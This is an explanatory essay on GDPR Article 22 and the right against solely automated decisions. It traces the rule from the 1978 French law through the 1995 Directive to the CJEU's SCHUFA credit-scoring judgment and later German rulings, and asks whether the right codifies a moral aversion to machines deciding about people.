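# Legal Rights Against Solely Automated Decisions and the Moral Aversion Behind Them

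## What these rights say and what moral aversion to machine decisions means

Several legal systems restrict the decisions a computer may make about a person without human help, or entitle the person to human review. The best-known of these rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. The article is short and abstract, so it is easiest to explain through the example of a loan application.

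Someone applies for a loan on a bank's website. A program uses her income and debts to calculate how likely she is to repay, and a few seconds later the bank refuses her application without any employee having looked at it. Recital 71 of the GDPR, a passage of the preamble that explains Article 22, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The European Commission's guidance page for companies, *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?*, also uses an online bank as its example. In *Your bank refuses to give you a loan*, Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, advises customers whose bank blames "the system" to ask for an explanation and, if necessary, contest the decision.

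### The text of Article 22

Under the GDPR, the applicant is the data subject, the person the data are about. The bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The program carries out profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, here her ability to repay.

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a right not to be subject to certain decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must either have legal effects on the person or affect her "similarly significantly". Profiling alone does not trigger the right. A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, such as the right to vote, or her legal status. A refused loan usually falls under the second kind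 of effect, since the applicant had no right to the money, though the refusal may matter to her as much as losing a right would.

The rule's scope depends on the word "solely". If a loan officer with the power to approve the loan had weighed the application herself, the bank's decision would not have been solely automated. Taken literally, the word would leave the rule with nothing to cover, because people write every program. In *Minding the machine*, a study of the provision that preceded Article 22, Bygrave (2000) argued for a looser reading, under which a decision is solely automated when nobody exercises real influence on the outcome, even if it goes out under an employee's name.

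The paragraph is worded as a right but works as a ban. The CJEU called it "a prohibition in principle" and held that it applies without anyone having to invoke it. A bank that makes such a decision without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if the applicant doesn't complain. The older provision, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, was weaker. It directed member states to grant a right, and as Bygrave noted, a state could comply by letting people object, which allowed automated decisions to continue for everyone who didn't.

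The second paragraph lists the exceptions. A controller may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the data subject has given explicit consent. An online bank would most naturally rely on the contract exception. The European Commission tells companies that "necessary" means there must be no other way to achieve the same goal. That is a demanding standard for lenders, because they employed loan officers to make these decisions long before they had scoring programs.

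Under the third paragraph, a controller that relies on a contract or consent must let the data subject obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Human intervention here means that a person reviews a decision the machine has already made. The paragraph does not mention decisions authorised by law, but the CJEU held that the safeguards in such a law must include at least the same rights.

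The fourth paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Even when one of the exceptions applies, the decision may not be based on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases require suitable safeguards.

Official explanations do not always distinguish human review before a decision goes out from human intervention afterwards. In its example, the European Commission tells the online bank to review the algorithm's decision before telling the customer. If a person genuinely reviewed the refusal at that point, the decision would not be solely automated and Article 22 would no longer apply. The article's third paragraph requires the bank to make a person available after the decision to any customer who wants one.

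Enforcement begins with the supervisory authorities, the national (in Germany also regional) data protection regulators, which handle complaints and can investigate and fine. A person who disagrees with an authority's decision can challenge it in a national court. If that court is unsure what the GDPR means, it can ask the CJEU, whose interpretation binds courts throughout the EU. The national court then decides the dispute itself. A woman known as OQ used this process after a lender refused her a loan because of negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She complained to the authority in Hesse in October 2018, lost there in June 2020 and appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether a credit score can itself be a "decision", and the CJEU ruled in December 2023, more than five years after her complaint.

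Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments meet, restored that structure in a compromise text, which its *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains. The Council was more willing to loosen the contract exception. Under the draft in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a bank could rely on that exception even where a human could have made the decision. The Council settled its negotiating position in October 2026, and according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations on the final text can start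 once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Until they finish, the current Article 22 still applies.

### Moral aversion and two other complaints

OQ asked SCHUFA to erase data that she said were incorrect and to tell her what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it invoked trade secrecy and would not reveal the factors behind the score or their weighting. Her complaints were therefore about accuracy and opacity, and she did not ask for a human to decide. A company can address both complaints without changing who decides, by correcting the data, improving the model and disclosing how the model works.

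Moral aversion to machine decisions is a different objection. It is the judgment that a machine should not decide a serious matter about a person, even if it decides well. To separate this from objections to error or secrecy, suppose that the bank's program predicts repayment better than any loan officer, and that the bank shows the applicant every fact the program used, the weight of each, and what would have led to an approval. If she is now content, her complaint was about error or secrecy. If she still thinks a person should have made the decision, her remaining objection may be moral aversion. Bygrave had something like this in mind in suggesting that a decision might significantly affect someone merely because "being judged by a machine" insults her dignity.

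Psychologists have a similar concept. Bigman and Gray, in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, define the aversion as seeing moral decisions by machines as less acceptable than those by adult humans. They found it even when participants read that the machine's decision had turned out well. This is close to the thought experiment, but an unreliable machine can still perform one successful operation, and a participant who reads about it may still fear the next case. The studies behind *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* posed the hypothetical more directly. Most participants did not oppose the use of AI, but most of those who did said their view would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial.

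Besides holding accuracy and explanation constant, the thought experiment needs a second step, in which a human applies the same formula to the same data. An objection is about machines as such only if it remains when the machine is perfect and fades when a human takes its place. As the CJEU describes it, a credit score rests on the assumption that a person will behave like others with comparable characteristics. An applicant may resent that however accurate the score is, because she wants the bank to judge her and not people like her. But a clerk with a printed table of points would treat her the same way, and if she would resent the clerk just as much, she objects to statistical judgment rather than to the machine. The same applies to the complaint that nobody listened to her, since a clerk who decides from the file does not listen either.

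This definition does not imply that the aversion is irrational. People may have reasons for it, such as that only a person can answer for a refusal, or that nobody should refuse a loan without being able to grasp what the refusal means to the applicant. Bigman and Gray traced the aversion partly to a perception that machines can neither fully think nor feel. The definition leaves open whether such reasons are good, which is a question for moral argument.

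In practice, people raise these complaints together, and one remedy can address all of them. A human reviewer may catch a mistake, explain the result, or simply provide the human involvement that the applicant thinks she was owed. It is therefore hard to tell from a right to human intervention which complaint it is meant to address.

### What it would mean for the law to codify the aversion

The claim that Article 22 codifies a moral aversion can be about the rule's origin, its content, or how well it matches public attitudes, and each of these requires different evidence.

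As a claim about origin, it means that lawmakers adopted the rule because they, or the people they answered to, held the aversion. The evidence lies in drafts, explanatory memoranda, parliamentary debates and the earlier national laws from which the drafters borrowed. It would be strong evidence for the claim if a drafter conceded that machines might decide accurately but still wanted to keep them away from certain decisions. A record that contained only concerns about wrong data, discrimination and secrecy would count against it. Real records tend to be more ambiguous. Bygrave quotes two reasons that the European Commission gave during the drafting of Article 15. One was that people lose their influence over important decisions when institutions decide on the basis of a "data shadow" alone. That worry would remain even if the machine were perfectly accurate, but it applies equally to a clerk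 who never meets the applicant. The other was that a human decision-maker may give too much weight to a result that looks objective, and so abdicate responsibility. Someone could share this worry about how people behave around machines without objecting to machine judgment in itself. Legislators who vote for the same text may also have different reasons for doing so.

The claim about content is that the rule forbids what the aversion condemns, whatever the motives behind the rule. We can test it by looking for decisions that one rules out and the other allows. The text of Article 22 contains evidence for and against the claim. In its favour, the rule applies because no human is involved, and none of the exceptions depends on accuracy. A bank cannot escape the prohibition simply by proving that its program makes fewer mistakes than its staff. Against it, the exceptions let machines make important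 decisions. A person who thinks that no machine should refuse a loan gains little from a rule that permits the refusal whenever a contract makes it necessary. Recital 71 also calls for sound statistical methods, the correction of inaccurate data and the prevention of discrimination, which address a complaint about accuracy. The exception for consent could be evidence for either side. It may fit the aversion if a machine's decision wrongs the applicant, since she may be able to waive that wrong, as a patient does by agreeing to an operation. It conflicts with the aversion if such decisions are wrong even when the applicant agrees to them.

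What a rule forbids depends on how courts and regulators interpret it, not only on its wording. If an employee could take a refusal outside Article 22 by signing it without reading the file, the rule would permit decisions effectively made by a machine and miss most of what the aversion condemns. A rule that required the employee to consider the case and be free to change the result would match the aversion much more closely.

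Surveys and experiments can test whether Article 22 fits current public opinion, but a finding that people distrust AI would not be enough, since they may distrust it for its errors. Better support would come from finding that people object to solely automated decisions on roughly the matters that Article 22 covers, and that their objections weaken roughly where the rule stops applying. That would be when the decision is trivial, when the machine only advises a human, or when the person concerned has agreed. The claim would be weaker if people did not care who decides on loans, or if they objected just as strongly to a machine that only advises. Evidence from one field may not carry over to another. Bigman and Gray's scenarios concerned driving, parole, surgery and military strikes, and someone who wants a human to decide on an operation may be happy for a program to decide on an overdraft.

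These claims can be true or false independently of one another. Legislators who felt the aversion strongly might have bargained with banks and tax offices and passed a rule that permits most of what they disliked. Legislators who worried only about errors might have banned machine decisions as the simplest precaution, and so forbidden exactly what the aversion condemns. A close fit between the rule and opinion today also would not show that opinion produced the rule. The European right dates from 1995, and some people who now answer surveys may have learned from the law that they are entitled to human involvement.

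## Where the right came from and the reasons lawmakers gave

The European rule on automated decisions began as a French one. In the early 1970s French officials were planning SAFARI, a system that would have given each person a single identifier across all public registers and files. In March 1974 *Le Monde* covered the plan under a headline that played on the system's name to suggest a hunt for the French, as Vitalis recalls in *Informatique et liberté*. The prime minister then stopped government departments from linking any more files without permission, and the government appointed a commission to propose safeguards.

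The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) looked for specific cases in which computers had damaged people's freedoms and found only a few. Private agencies were offering to warn employers about workers they considered untrustworthy, for example, but still kept their files by hand. The commission expected the risks to grow as the state built databases covering tens of millions of people, and it recommended acting early. French lawmakers therefore wrote the rule as a precaution, before machines made many decisions about people.

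### From a French ban to Article 22

The second article of the French government's bill of August 1976 prohibited court rulings and administrative decisions based solely on automated processing if they involved an assessment of human behaviour. The rule therefore did not cover routine calculations. The commission had likewise seen no danger in files that apply precise rules to objective facts, as payroll systems do. Celeste and De Gregorio explain in *Digital Humanism* that the bill's third article gave people a separate right to know and contest the data and logic that a computer had used against them.

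Parliament rewrote the rule before it became Article 2 of the Act of 6 January 1978. By November 1977 the text of the Sénat, the upper house, had a separate sentence on courts. That sentence dropped the word "only", so a judge assessing someone's behaviour could not rely on a computer-generated profile even as one factor among several. Parliament kept "only" for administrative decisions and extended this weaker ban to private decisions. It also added a condition that both bans applied only if the processing defined the person's "profile or personality".

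Few other lawmakers followed. The OECD's privacy guidelines of 1980 had no such rule, and neither did the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection. Bygrave counted fewer than a handful of countries that had one before the EU acted.

In 1990 the European Commission proposed a data protection directive that copied the French sentence on administrative and private decisions almost word for word, including its reference to a profile, but left out court rulings. The proposal would have required member states to grant people a right not to be subject to these decisions, whereas French law forbade them. Like the French Act, the proposed article listed no exceptions.

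The exceptions were added during the negotiations. Djeffal (2020) reproduces the successive drafts in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. In 1992 the European Parliament wanted to exempt cases in which the person had requested or consented to the assessment, and to let people challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavourable result. The European Commission rejected consent as an exception, but its amended draft allowed machine decisions under a contract or an authorising law. A company that relied on a contract and had not granted the person's request had to let the person defend their point of view. The final Directive lists this only as an example of a suitable safeguard. According to Djeffal, members of the Council disagreed about whether the Directive should contain a rule on automated decisions at all.

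Article 15 of the 1995 Directive covered any decision that had legal effects for a person or significantly affected them, if it was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate "certain personal aspects" such as creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. This wording defined decisions by their effects, not by who made them. Celeste and De Gregorio observe that it could therefore include court rulings again, though without the stricter protection that French law gave them.

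The European Commission's 2012 draft to replace the Directive allowed consent as an exception and listed the right to obtain human intervention as one possible safeguard. Under the European Parliament's 2014 version, profiling with significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and had to include a human assessment. The final 2016 text returned to "solely" but made human intervention a minimum safeguard wherever a controller relies on a contract or consent.

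The final text also dropped the requirement of a profile. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", and Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, takes this to mean that profiling is only one example of what the rule covers. Some commentators still think the rule covers only decisions that involve profiling.

| Text | Decisions covered | Profile required? | Form | Exceptions |
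|---|---|---|---|---|
| French bill, 1976 | Court rulings and administrative decisions assessing behaviour | No | Ban | None |
| French Act, 1978 | Court rulings (even partial reliance); administrative and private decisions (sole reliance) | Yes | Ban | None |
| Directive proposal, 1990 | Administrative and private decisions assessing conduct | Yes | Right | None |
| Directive, Article 15, 1995 | Any decision with legal or significant effects | Processing must evaluate "personal aspects" | Right, which states could turn into a ban | Contract, law |
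| GDPR, Article 22, 2016 | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | No, on Bygrave's reading | Worded as a right; a ban according to the CJEU | Contract, law, explicit consent |

Over these forty years, the rule came to depend on how much a decision affects a person rather than on whether a computer has judged them. The French rule applied when a computer assessed someone's behaviour, even if little depended on the result. If Bygrave is right about profiling, Article 22 can apply to a program that works out a benefit from fixed rules without evaluating anyone's character, provided the result matters enough. The French Act more clearly expresses the objection to a machine judging someone as a person. Even after its 2019 amendments, the Act still bars French courts from basing a ruling, wholly or partly, on automated processing meant to define someone's personality.

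Bygrave argued that Article 22 gave people a right they could choose to exercise, a reading that fitted the article's wording and drafting history. The CJEU, however, has treated the article as a prohibition, which in effect restores the original French position.

### Why people rarely used Article 15

Article 15 had little practical effect, and Bygrave had identified most of the reasons by 2000. The first was that decisions without any human participation still seemed far from common, although computers often helped to set credit ratings, insurance premiums and welfare payments.

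A person who did face such a decision had to meet the three conditions that Article 22 still sets and a fourth, that the processing evaluated personal aspects. All four were ambiguous, and a company could dispute any of them. Bygrave found that neither the Directive's preamble nor its preparatory documents did much to clarify the conditions.

In countries that implemented the article as a right to object, a person first had to find out that no human had taken part in the decision. In Bygrave's view, even a successful objection only obliged the organisation to critically review the criteria behind the decision, not to change them or consider anything else about the person.

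The contract exception narrowed the right further by requiring no safeguards if the organisation had granted the person's request. Bygrave imagined a bank's program that offers a customer a loan but ignores circumstances that would have entitled her to a larger loan on better terms. She may be satisfied with the offer, and Article 15 might not cover it anyway, since she asked for a loan and got one. The article added less in the public sector, where many countries already let citizens appeal against official decisions. It mattered most for private companies, which were also best placed to use the contract exception.

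### Moral objections, error and power in the preparatory texts

The clearest moral objections in the record come from France. The Commission Informatique et libertés wrote that however refined computers became, some nuances of feeling and morality would remain foreign to them. It approved of using computers to prepare decisions, as long as people then exercised their own judgment. But it called leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to a computer an abdication ("quelle démission"), thereby accusing the people who hand over the decision of a moral failing. The remark about nuances is harder to classify as purely moral, because a machine that misses them will also make worse decisions.

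Jacques Thyraud, who reported on the bill for the Senate's law committee in 1977, came closer to moral aversion. His report discussed "crime coefficients" in the United States and, as Djeffal relates, warned that decisions could lose their "humane character". It defended the special ban for courts as a way to preserve the nature of a judicial decision, which was "certainly fallible, but essentially human". The committee did not claim that a computer might make fewer mistakes than a judge, but it admitted that judges make mistakes and still wanted human judges, so its argument did not depend on accuracy. The bill's third article already let people contest wrong data and hidden logic, which also suggests that the ban in the second article served some further purpose.

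However, the committee's remark is weak evidence about Article 22. The committee was explaining why judges should not use computer profiles, and the European Commission left that part of the French rule out of its 1990 proposal.

Both the French and the European documents express fears about responsibility. Thyraud's report warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where a decision required someone to interpret the law. In 1992 the European Commission similarly worried that officials would defer to results that looked objective. The French commission had described how this might happen. It said that people believe computers do not make mistakes, and that a computer can indeed detect contradictions in its data but cannot be surprised by reasoning that is logically correct and still wrong or unfair. It added that whoever uses the result will usually have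 an interest in invoking the computer's authority. The commission also argued that the models governments were beginning to use for planning shift power to the specialists who built them, because an official who cannot examine how a model works has only common sense with which to challenge it.

These reasons mainly concern error and who holds power, though they include the moral idea that a person should answer for a decision. They also fit the rule poorly. A ban on solely automated decisions may not cover the case the European Commission described, because an official who defers to a computer is still part of the process. A legislator worried mainly about deference would have more reason to choose the French rule for courts, which forbade even partial reliance on a profile, or the European Parliament's wording, "solely or predominantly".

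The European Commission's other reason, the "data shadow" argument of 1990, rested on people's interest in taking part in decisions that are important to them. The Council of Europe wrote this interest into Convention 108 when it modernised the treaty in 2018, giving people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having [their] views taken into consideration". A right to be consulted would not satisfy someone who thinks that a machine should not make the decision at all.

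Power was also the French commission's main concern. It concluded that the greatest threats were tighter social control and more unequal social relations, because computers were expensive and mostly served the state, large cities, banks, insurers and big companies. It acknowledged that some problems were older than computers. People had been unable to inspect or correct many paper files, and civilisation as a whole already tended to sort individuals into categories. These complaints would apply equally to human clerks using paper records.

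The documents therefore only partly support the claim that the right came from moral aversion. Moral aversion was one of the reasons for the French rule, and probably an important one where courts were concerned. The reasons stated in Brussels were participation and responsibility, and neither depends on moral aversion. In 1992 the European Commission also described the "misuse" of data processing in decision-making as a problem that might become serious in future. Djeffal infers from this that the Commission must have thought some uses legitimate.

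### Dignity, digital humanism and the American contrast

Several scholars nevertheless trace the rule to human dignity. In 2000, Bygrave quoted European Commission statements that do not mention dignity and wrote only that one could read such a concern into them. Bygrave later wrote more firmly that every generation of the rule rests "first and foremost" on fear for human dignity "in the face of machine determinism", and that worries about error and discrimination only add to this fear. Bygrave explains the fear as a concern that people should take part in important decisions about others, shape them and remain responsible for them. This explanation matches the preparatory documents well, but it makes "dignity" largely a name for the interests in participation and responsibility. The appeal to dignity therefore adds little new evidence that lawmakers objected to machines as such.

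Celeste and De Gregorio argue that the GDPR expresses a "digital humanism", in which human beings and their dignity rank above machines, technology and economic efficiency. They borrow the idea from the constitution of the German state of Bremen, which places human beings above technology and machines. On their account, Article 22 allows automation for minor matters because it is efficient, but restricts it when a decision seriously affects someone's life, even though this is less efficient. They add that people are too complex for any machine to understand completely, and that even a machine that understood 99.9% of human nature should not decide alone, because the remaining 0.1% deserves respect.

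This would be an almost pure form of moral aversion, but the historical account has gaps. Celeste and De Gregorio concede that neither Article 22 nor Recital 71 states the values behind the rule. They infer those values from European constitutions, partly to guide how courts should interpret the article. In places they also argue from error, pointing out that machines can repeat a mistake for longer than a person would and that algorithms can discriminate. The article's exceptions are another problem, since it is hard to see how a contract could justify violating someone's dignity. Celeste and De Gregorio answer that the right to human intervention lets the person have the decision "re-humanised" afterwards. That may make the article coherent, but it doesn't show that its drafters thought of it this way.

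Djeffal reads the same history in almost the opposite way. In Djeffal's account, lawmakers began with a flat prohibition based on imagined future machines and gradually replaced it with a rule that separates lawful from unlawful uses. By 2012 the European Commission also wanted to avoid holding back useful services. Djeffal concludes that Article 22 now works as a duty of design, under which organisations that use automated decisions must build protection for people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests into their systems. The right measures depend on the case. For example, explaining how a program selects tax returns for a fraud check would teach people how to evade it, so independent oversight might protect taxpayers better.

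If Djeffal is right, the aversion was present at the beginning and lawmakers have weakened it since. The growing list of exceptions supports this. But the European Parliament's 2014 draft shows that the trend was not steady, and the CJEU went against it by treating the article as a prohibition. The duty of design also rests on the clause about safeguards, which governs decisions that the article permits, so it explains less about why the article forbids the others.

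*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) compares Europe with the United States. European law gave people a right to a human in the process to protect their dignity, while American law promoted full automation and treated computers as fair and objective. Jones attributes the difference to the political cultures in which the two bodies of law developed. The French and European documents fit this contrast. The "crime coefficients" that alarmed French senators were American, and in 1992 the European Commission saw danger in the apparent objectivity that American policy welcomed. In an earlier article, Jones criticised laws that focus on automation itself, arguing that people and machines depend on each other and that humans "will always be in the loop". If so, a sharp legal line between human and automated decisions may misdescribe how organisations work, whatever moral view lies behind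 it.

The comparison strengthens the case for a moral origin, because fear of error alone does not easily explain why two societies with similar computers wrote such different laws. But a general European concern for dignity cannot be the whole explanation. Germany's constitution begins with human dignity, and in 1983 its constitutional court relied on that article when it recognised a right to control one's own data. The court did not address automated decisions in that judgment, however, and Germany's early data protection laws contained no rule on such decisions. The rule reached Germany and most of Europe through a directive modelled on the law of one country, where a scandal over a government database had made computers a political issue.

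## What counts as a decision with significant effects

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision and the decision has a significant enough effect on the person it concerns. A bank's refusal of a loan clearly meets both requirements. These requirements are harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it, or when a program takes many small steps that affect someone's income only when added together. The CJEU first interpreted the article in December 2023, in OQ's case.

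### How the CJEU turned a credit score into a decision

SCHUFA gave OQ a score of 85.96%, according to Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023). When she asked about it, SCHUFA replied that it only sent information to its clients, who made the decisions about contracts. The administrative court in Wiesbaden doubted this, because the score normally determined whether a lender would deal with someone and on what terms. It therefore asked whether the score itself could be the decision.

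The GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU noted that Article 22 covers acts that significantly affect a person as well as acts with legal effects, and that under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure". It concluded that the term was broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will make her payments.

The Court devoted only one paragraph to the condition that the decision be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring met the GDPR's definition of profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the score as automated in its question. The Court did not consider what the lender's employees did with the score.

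The CJEU discussed the lender only when considering the effect on OQ. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The CJEU held that such a score affects a person at least significantly, and that calculating it is therefore itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result. The ruling depends on the Wiesbaden court's finding of fact. In its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), the CJEU described scoring as prohibited in principle "in so far as" SCHUFA's clients give it a determining role.

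The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA's score would be treated as preparation, and Article 22's safeguards would not apply to it. Companies could then avoid the article by dividing the work between them. The applicant would also struggle to find out how the score was produced. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but SCHUFA would not have to provide it because it had made no decision, and the bank generally would not have it.

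The Court said that Article 22 protects people against the particular risks of automated processing, and the risks it took from Recital 71 were discrimination and error. None of this reasoning relies on moral aversion to machine decisions, but a person with that aversion might still welcome the result, because a machine's score can fall under the prohibition even if a bank employee signs the refusal, provided that the bank nearly always follows the score.

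### What the judgment leaves open about human involvement

Genicot noticed that the Court seemed to have swapped two conditions. The bank's reliance on the score bears most naturally on whether the score is a "decision", but the Court examined it under "effects". Many commentators have since placed that reliance under "solely automated", which the Court did not do. In Privacy Laws & Business (2025), for example, Cooper and colleagues at the law firm Covington wrote that, under the judgment, scoring counts as solely automated if the third party draws strongly on the score.

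Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, goes further and argues that the Court confirmed a rule that a human must genuinely evaluate the machine's output rather than rubber-stamp it. The paragraphs Mike cites list the safeguards that must accompany a permitted automated decision, including the right to obtain human intervention afterwards, but they do not contain this rule.

The Court avoided defining meaningful human involvement by finding an earlier decision, SCHUFA's score, in which no human had taken part. It did not ask whether anyone at the bank had the authority to depart from the score or took the time to read the file. If a loan officer routinely follows the score, the judgment treats the score, rather than the bank's refusal, as the solely automated decision.

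This leaves open what happens when a bank calculates its own score and its own staff then decide. The Court tied its argument about the gap to cases with three parties. Part of that argument still applies to a single bank, which could try to avoid Article 22 by describing its score as mere preparation for the decision. But the bank would have the information that the applicant needs, so the argument about access to it would be much weaker.

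### Whether Article 22 is a ban or a right to object

The judgment also settled a dispute about whether people must invoke Article 22 before it protects them. Mike counts Brkan, Bygrave (for work with Mendoza) and the Article 29 Working Party, the body in which European data protection regulators then cooperated, among those who read the article as a ban. Tosoni, in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions* (2021), and Thouvenin and colleagues, in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (2022), argued that the article grants a right that the data subject must exercise, a reading Bygrave also defended.

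The wording supports Tosoni and Thouvenin, who read Article 22 of the GDPR as a right to object rather than a ban. Article 9 states that the processing of sensitive data "shall be prohibited", whereas Article 22 refers to a right, so the drafters evidently knew how to write an explicit ban. However, the exceptions in Article 22 suggest that it is a ban. If it only let people object, an exception for explicit consent would do little, since someone who is content with an automated decision would not object.

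Under the old Article 15, automated decisions could stand for everyone who did not object. A mere right to object would have kept this weakness. Mike adds that requiring people to object would most burden those least able to do so.

The CJEU dealt with these arguments briefly. It adopted the view of its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, and noted that the GDPR authorises solely automated decisions only in the cases it lists. The ban makes Article 22 look more like a codified moral objection, because it treats a machine's decision as wrong unless justified. But lawmakers also use such bans for ordinary risks, and the Court's stated reasons were about risk.

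### What German courts and lawmakers did next

The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether § 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which set conditions for the use of scores, qualified as an exception authorised by national law. The Wiesbaden court had serious doubts, partly because the provision regulated the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU warned that if § 31 did not qualify, SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition.

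The regional court in Bayreuth took that step in April 2025, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*. A woman had asked several banks for consumer loans of around 2,500 or 3,000 euros, and all of them had refused, mostly without explanation. The credit agency that supplied her scores argued that it made no decisions and that its contracts forbade clients to process the scores automatically. It also wanted her to prove that each bank had relied on the score.

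The court instead presumed, unless proven otherwise, that the banks had relied on the scores, because they had paid for them. It thought a bank that handles such loans in bulk would be highly unusual if it individually reviewed a refusal after a bad score, although for much larger loans a score might be one criterion among several. The woman still had to show that a client of the agency had refused her a specific transaction. She told the judges that the refusals had made her feel like an outcast. The court found that § 31 was not a valid exception and awarded her 3,000 euros for non-material harm.

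Unlike OQ, she had also demanded that the agency stop scoring her by automated means alone. The court dismissed this demand as inadmissible, because whether automated scoring is lawful depends on the individual case. The wording of the demand probably came from lawyers, since the claimant in OLG Nürnberg (2025), a case before the higher regional court in Nuremberg, asked for very similar orders and the same minimum of 5,000 euros. We can therefore infer little from it about whether either claimant felt a moral aversion to automated decisions.

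Other German courts were less receptive. The lower court in the Nuremberg case had dismissed the claim. It held, as a court in Traunstein had, that calculating the scores did not breach Article 22. In OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich held that automated scoring is not unlawful in itself, because the legitimate interests of the agency and its clients usually justify it. The court saw no basis for a blanket injunction. This is compatible with the CJEU's judgment, which does not forbid a score that nobody relies on. But as Cooper and colleagues point out, legitimate interest is not among Article 22's exceptions, so it cannot justify a score that counts as a decision.

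The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on 21 October 2026 in four cases about how much SCHUFA must reveal. The claimants had already received their scores, the default risk attached to each score, and the types of data used, but they also wanted to know how the scores were calculated. According to Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, the court partly set aside the judgments under appeal and sent the cases back. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the test is whether a company's decision about a contract depended decisively on the score.

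According to Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, the court made this easier to prove by presuming that a score was the reason for a refusal if a company refuses a contract shortly after receiving it. Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people can now demand a fuller explanation only once a score has harmed them. In Hubrig's view, this reduces a right to know how one is being assessed to a way of limiting damage afterwards.

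In 2023, Genicot foresaw the difficulty that if a score is a decision only when someone relies on it, the same score can be a decision at one bank and only information at another. But the agency must inform people before it processes their data, when it cannot yet know how its clients will use the score. Genicot suggested treating every credit agency score as a decision, and pointed to a US law that requires agencies to disclose scores regardless of how they are later used. The German presumption helps people after a refusal but does not address this timing problem.

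German lawmakers responded by authorising scores under new conditions. An earlier bill lapsed at the end of the previous parliament, but a new § 37a replaced § 31 on 20 November 2026. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a decision by Germany's data protection authorities, classifies § 37a as an exception to the ban in Article 22(1). An agency still needs a separate legal basis for processing the data. The authorities added that agencies relying on legitimate interests should take the new limits into account even when a score is not used in an automated decision.

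Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists age, sex, name, account movements and address data among the inputs that scores may no longer use. These limits address discrimination and intrusion, and an agency can comply with all of them without involving a person in the calculation. The CJEU had read Article 22 as a ban on scores that determine whether someone gets credit. The German parliament then used an exception to let such scores continue with better inputs, which would not satisfy someone who objects to a machine making the decision.

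### How serious the effect must be

A refused loan is serious enough for Article 22, but most of the many decisions that algorithms make each day in managing drivers and couriers are minor. In 2021, the Amsterdam District Court considered such decisions in cases that drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Mike reports that the court looked for effects that were "impactful, long-term or lasting".

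Uber's allocation of rides did not meet that standard, because losing a particular ride had only a short-term economic effect. Temporary suspensions after a program had flagged possible fraud did not meet it either, because Uber could reverse them. Ola's automated fines for poor performance did meet it, because the court regarded them as sanctions that changed the drivers' contractual rights. It ordered Ola to stop. A 2023 appeal about drivers whom Uber had dismissed depended mainly on whether humans had really taken part in the decisions.

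Mike explains these results by whether a decision changes the driver's standing on the platform. The amount of money cannot explain them, since a small fine may cost a driver less than a week of poor rides. A driver who misses a ride loses one opportunity but keeps her standing, which Mike calls "transactional non-selection". A fine, a flag or a lower ranking is a "positional assessment", an automated judgment of her behaviour that changes which opportunities she gets later. On Mike's account, such a judgment meets the threshold if the driver cannot readily reverse it and it determines her access to something substantial, such as her livelihood.

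The distinction also fits a decision by Italy's data protection authority about the delivery company Deliveroo. The company used a program to rank couriers, and the ranking determined who could book the busiest and best-paid hours. Any single shift mattered little, but a courier's low rank carried over from week to week. Mike applies similar reasoning to a program that Austria's public employment service used to sort jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. Counsellors gave less support to people in the lowest group. Austria's data protection authority found the program unlawful, but a court overturned that finding because a statute provided a public-interest justification.

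Mike's test works less well for single high-stakes decisions. Recital 71's main example is a bank refusing a loan, but the refusal may leave no record that affects the applicant's next request, so her standing may not change at all. The test is also hard to reconcile with Mike's own view that many minor steps can together have a significant effect. If a program gave a driver worse rides for a year, she would lose a large part of her income through missed opportunities alone. Mike accepts that a court might apply Article 22 if she could prove this, so the test is better treated as a strong indication than as a definition.

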